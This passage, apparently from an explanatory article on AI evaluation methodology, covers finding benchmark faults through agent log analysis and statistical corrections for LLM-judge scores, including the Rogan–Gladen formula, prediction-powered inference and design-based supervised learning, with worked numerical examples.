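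The logs also revealed an extraction error in AssistantBench, which tests how well agents find information on the web. Agents could decline to answer by leaving the answer blank, but separate instructions told them to mark the task as unsuccessful and explain why. The benchmark then treated the explanation as an answer, so an agent that tried to decline could lose points for a wrong answer.

People checked 116 of Docent's findings and confirmed 87%, 100% and 94% of them on three benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues did not measure how many cases the tool missed, because that would have meant reading long logs where the tool had found nothing.

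*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) tested automated searches for four kinds of fault, including broken tools and unclear answer formats. In five widely used benchmarks, the searches found genuine faults, including some that people would probably have missed in a random check. They missed other faults, and their accuracy varied with the benchmark, the kind of fault and the model doing the search. The human reviewers could see the search results while labelling the test logs, so the measured accuracy may be too high, as in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment with suggested labels.

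Mohl and colleagues calculate that ruling out a fault rate above 5% takes about 75 logs with no detected faults if reviewers detect 80% of faults, or 120 if an automated search detects only half. These numbers match the 3/(n × d) rule for imperfect checkers, where n is the number of logs and d is the share of faults detected.

Finding a fault this way can lead directly to a repair. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test on which researchers at Transluce, an AI research group, raised performance by 10% just by installing missing software packages. But a search can find only what the log contains. If a podcast log has the transcript but not the audio, nobody can use it to check a speaker's identity by voice.

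### Correcting a score with human labels

When a team can't repair a grader, it can sometimes correct the average score. People grade a sample of the items, and the team uses the differences between the human and machine grades to adjust the rest.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It uses two properties of the judge. Sensitivity is the share of right items that the judge marks right, and specificity is the share of wrong items that it marks wrong. The observed score combines correctly accepted right items with mistakenly accepted wrong ones:

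observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose two parties both score 60%, but the judge fails to recognise more of B's right answers.

| Party | Observed score | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected score |
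|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 61% |
| B | 60% | 0.85 | 0.95 | 69% |

The tie becomes an eight-point lead for B. If the judge had the same sensitivity and specificity for both parties, then apart from chance variation, the observed gap would be the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). As long as the two rates added up to more than 1, the correction could change the size of the gap but not the order of the parties.

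The correction adds uncertainty because the team estimates both rates from a limited number of labels. With 100 randomly chosen labels for each party, the margin of error on B's lead is about nine points, even if the judge has graded an unlimited number of other items, so the lead could still be due to chance. With 200 labels each, the margin falls to about 6.5 points.

### Adding the human–machine difference

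Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced, corrects the average without estimating sensitivity and specificity:

corrected average = machine average on unlabelled items + average of (human grade − machine grade) on labelled items

Suppose a judge marks 60% of one party's 5,000 unlabelled items correct. On another 200 items, chosen at random, the judge marks 118 (59%) correct and people mark 136 (68%) correct. Adding the nine-point difference to the judge's 60% gives a corrected score of 69%.

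The 200 human grades alone would give nearly the same estimate, 68%, but with a margin of error of 6.5 points. If the judge and the human graders disagreed on only 24 of the 200 items, combining their grades would reduce the margin to 4.8 points. Getting that margin without the judge would take about 360 human grades.

A poor judge could make the estimate less precise than one based on human grades alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies every machine grade by an adjustable weight. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 removes the judge's grades. Any fixed weight gives the right answer on average, so the team can choose one that reduces the margin of error. The savings may be modest when a judge grades models as strong as itself. Kohli reports that Dorner and colleagues proved in 2025 that no correction method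 can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half in that case.

### Why each party needs its own labels

The Rogan–Gladen formula is practical because a team could measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity once and use them for every model. Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works when the new items are easier or harder than the labelled ones, as long as the judge's two rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference, by contrast, normally requires the labelled and unlabelled items to come from the same distribution.

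Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when the rates differ between models. Two judges graded Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions with known answers, so Fiedler could compare each correction with the truth. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points, for one of the judges, Mistral Large.

| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
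|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| No correction | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels for each model | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference, labels for each model | +14.9 | −0.9 |

In biology, correcting with shared labels made a wrong result much worse. The judge was only slightly better than chance on Gemma's answers, where sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09, against 0.38 on Qwen's. Because the correction formula divides by this number, a low value turns small errors in the other figures into large errors in the score.

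Using separate labels removed the confident wrong answer, but the corrected estimates were still unreliable. The Rogan–Gladen estimate for biology had an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points, which is too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, but its interval, from +5.9 to +23.7 points, did not include the true lead. A team with a judge this poor should find a better one or rely on human grades.

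Fiedler recommends that anyone publishing judge-based scores state whether the scores are corrected, where the labels came from, and how accurate the judge was on each model, with margins of error. Readers can then see whether the judge's accuracy differed between models, which an overall accuracy figure would not show.

### Labels chosen by a known rule

A team may want to label more items from a speaker with a short list, or more of the cases where two judges disagree. A plain average of those labels would be misleading because the sample doesn't represent the whole collection. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) solves this with design-based supervised learning, which requires every item to have a known, non-zero chance of receiving a human label.

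The team trains a program to predict the human label from the machine's label and other details. It trains the program on some labelled items and applies it to others, so that no item's own label influences its prediction. It then calculates an adjusted value for every item:

adjusted value = prediction + (R / π) × (human label − prediction)

R is 1 if a person labelled the item and 0 otherwise, and π is the item's chance of being labelled. Suppose the predicted grade is 0.6 for each of ten similar, correct forecasts, and a person labels one of them, chosen at random. That forecast's adjusted value is 0.6 + 10 × 0.4 = 4.6, while the other nine stay at 0.6. A value of 4.6 makes no sense as a single grade, but the ten values average 1, which is the correct result.

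The adjusted values can also go into a regression, for example to test whether hosts forecast better on some topics than on others. Egami and colleagues show that correction matters even when the machine labels are good. In a simulation where 90% of the machine's labels were right, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true answer only 40% of the time. In a test on real texts, a model labelled misinformation with 77.6% accuracy, and the uncorrected intervals contained the true share in 0.6% of trials. With 100 human labels and the correction, the intervals contained it in 96.2% of trials.

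The method allows for any amount of error in the machine's labels, but it assumes that the human labels are correct, so people have to label from the original source. If they graded only the extractor's summary, which invented a forecast for Jason, they would change the judge's verdict from "wrong" to "right" because Trump did win, and Jason would get credit for a prediction he never made.

Somebody listening to the recording would mark that record as not a forecast. The team then has to estimate how many genuine forecasts the table contains for each host and how many of those were right, and divide the second number by the first. Forecasts credited to the wrong host also need to move to the correct host's list.

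### Items that never entered the table

None of these methods can recover a dropped item from the table alone. In the earlier example, uneven losses raised host B's score from 55% to 61.1%. If the judge grades every extracted forecast correctly, human graders will agree with all its verdicts, so the statistical correction will be zero and the score will stay at 61.1%.

Labeling more forecasts from the table won't correct for the ones missing from it. Design-based supervised learning requires every forecast to have a nonzero chance of entering the human sample, and for a missing forecast that probability, π in the formula, is zero.

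If a team measures the extractor's capture rates by listening to the recordings, it can correct for uneven losses. It multiplies the observed odds of a right forecast by w/c, the capture rate for wrong forecasts divided by the rate for right ones, which brings B back to 55%. But if the team estimates the two rates from 100 right and 100 wrong forecasts, B's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 59%. The correction also applies only to the average and doesn't show what the missing forecasts were, and each host needs separate capture rates.

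A similar calculation can correct for items placed in the wrong party's list. It divides the observed gap between the two parties by (1 − a − b), where a and b are the shares of each list that belong to the other party. This works only if the misplaced items are typical of the party they came from. In Xin and colleagues' insurance data they weren't, and the calculation would have widened a gap that was already too large.

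The earlier plan for spot checks avoids both problems. It samples stretches of the recording instead of rows in the table, so every forecast has a known chance of being reviewed by a person.
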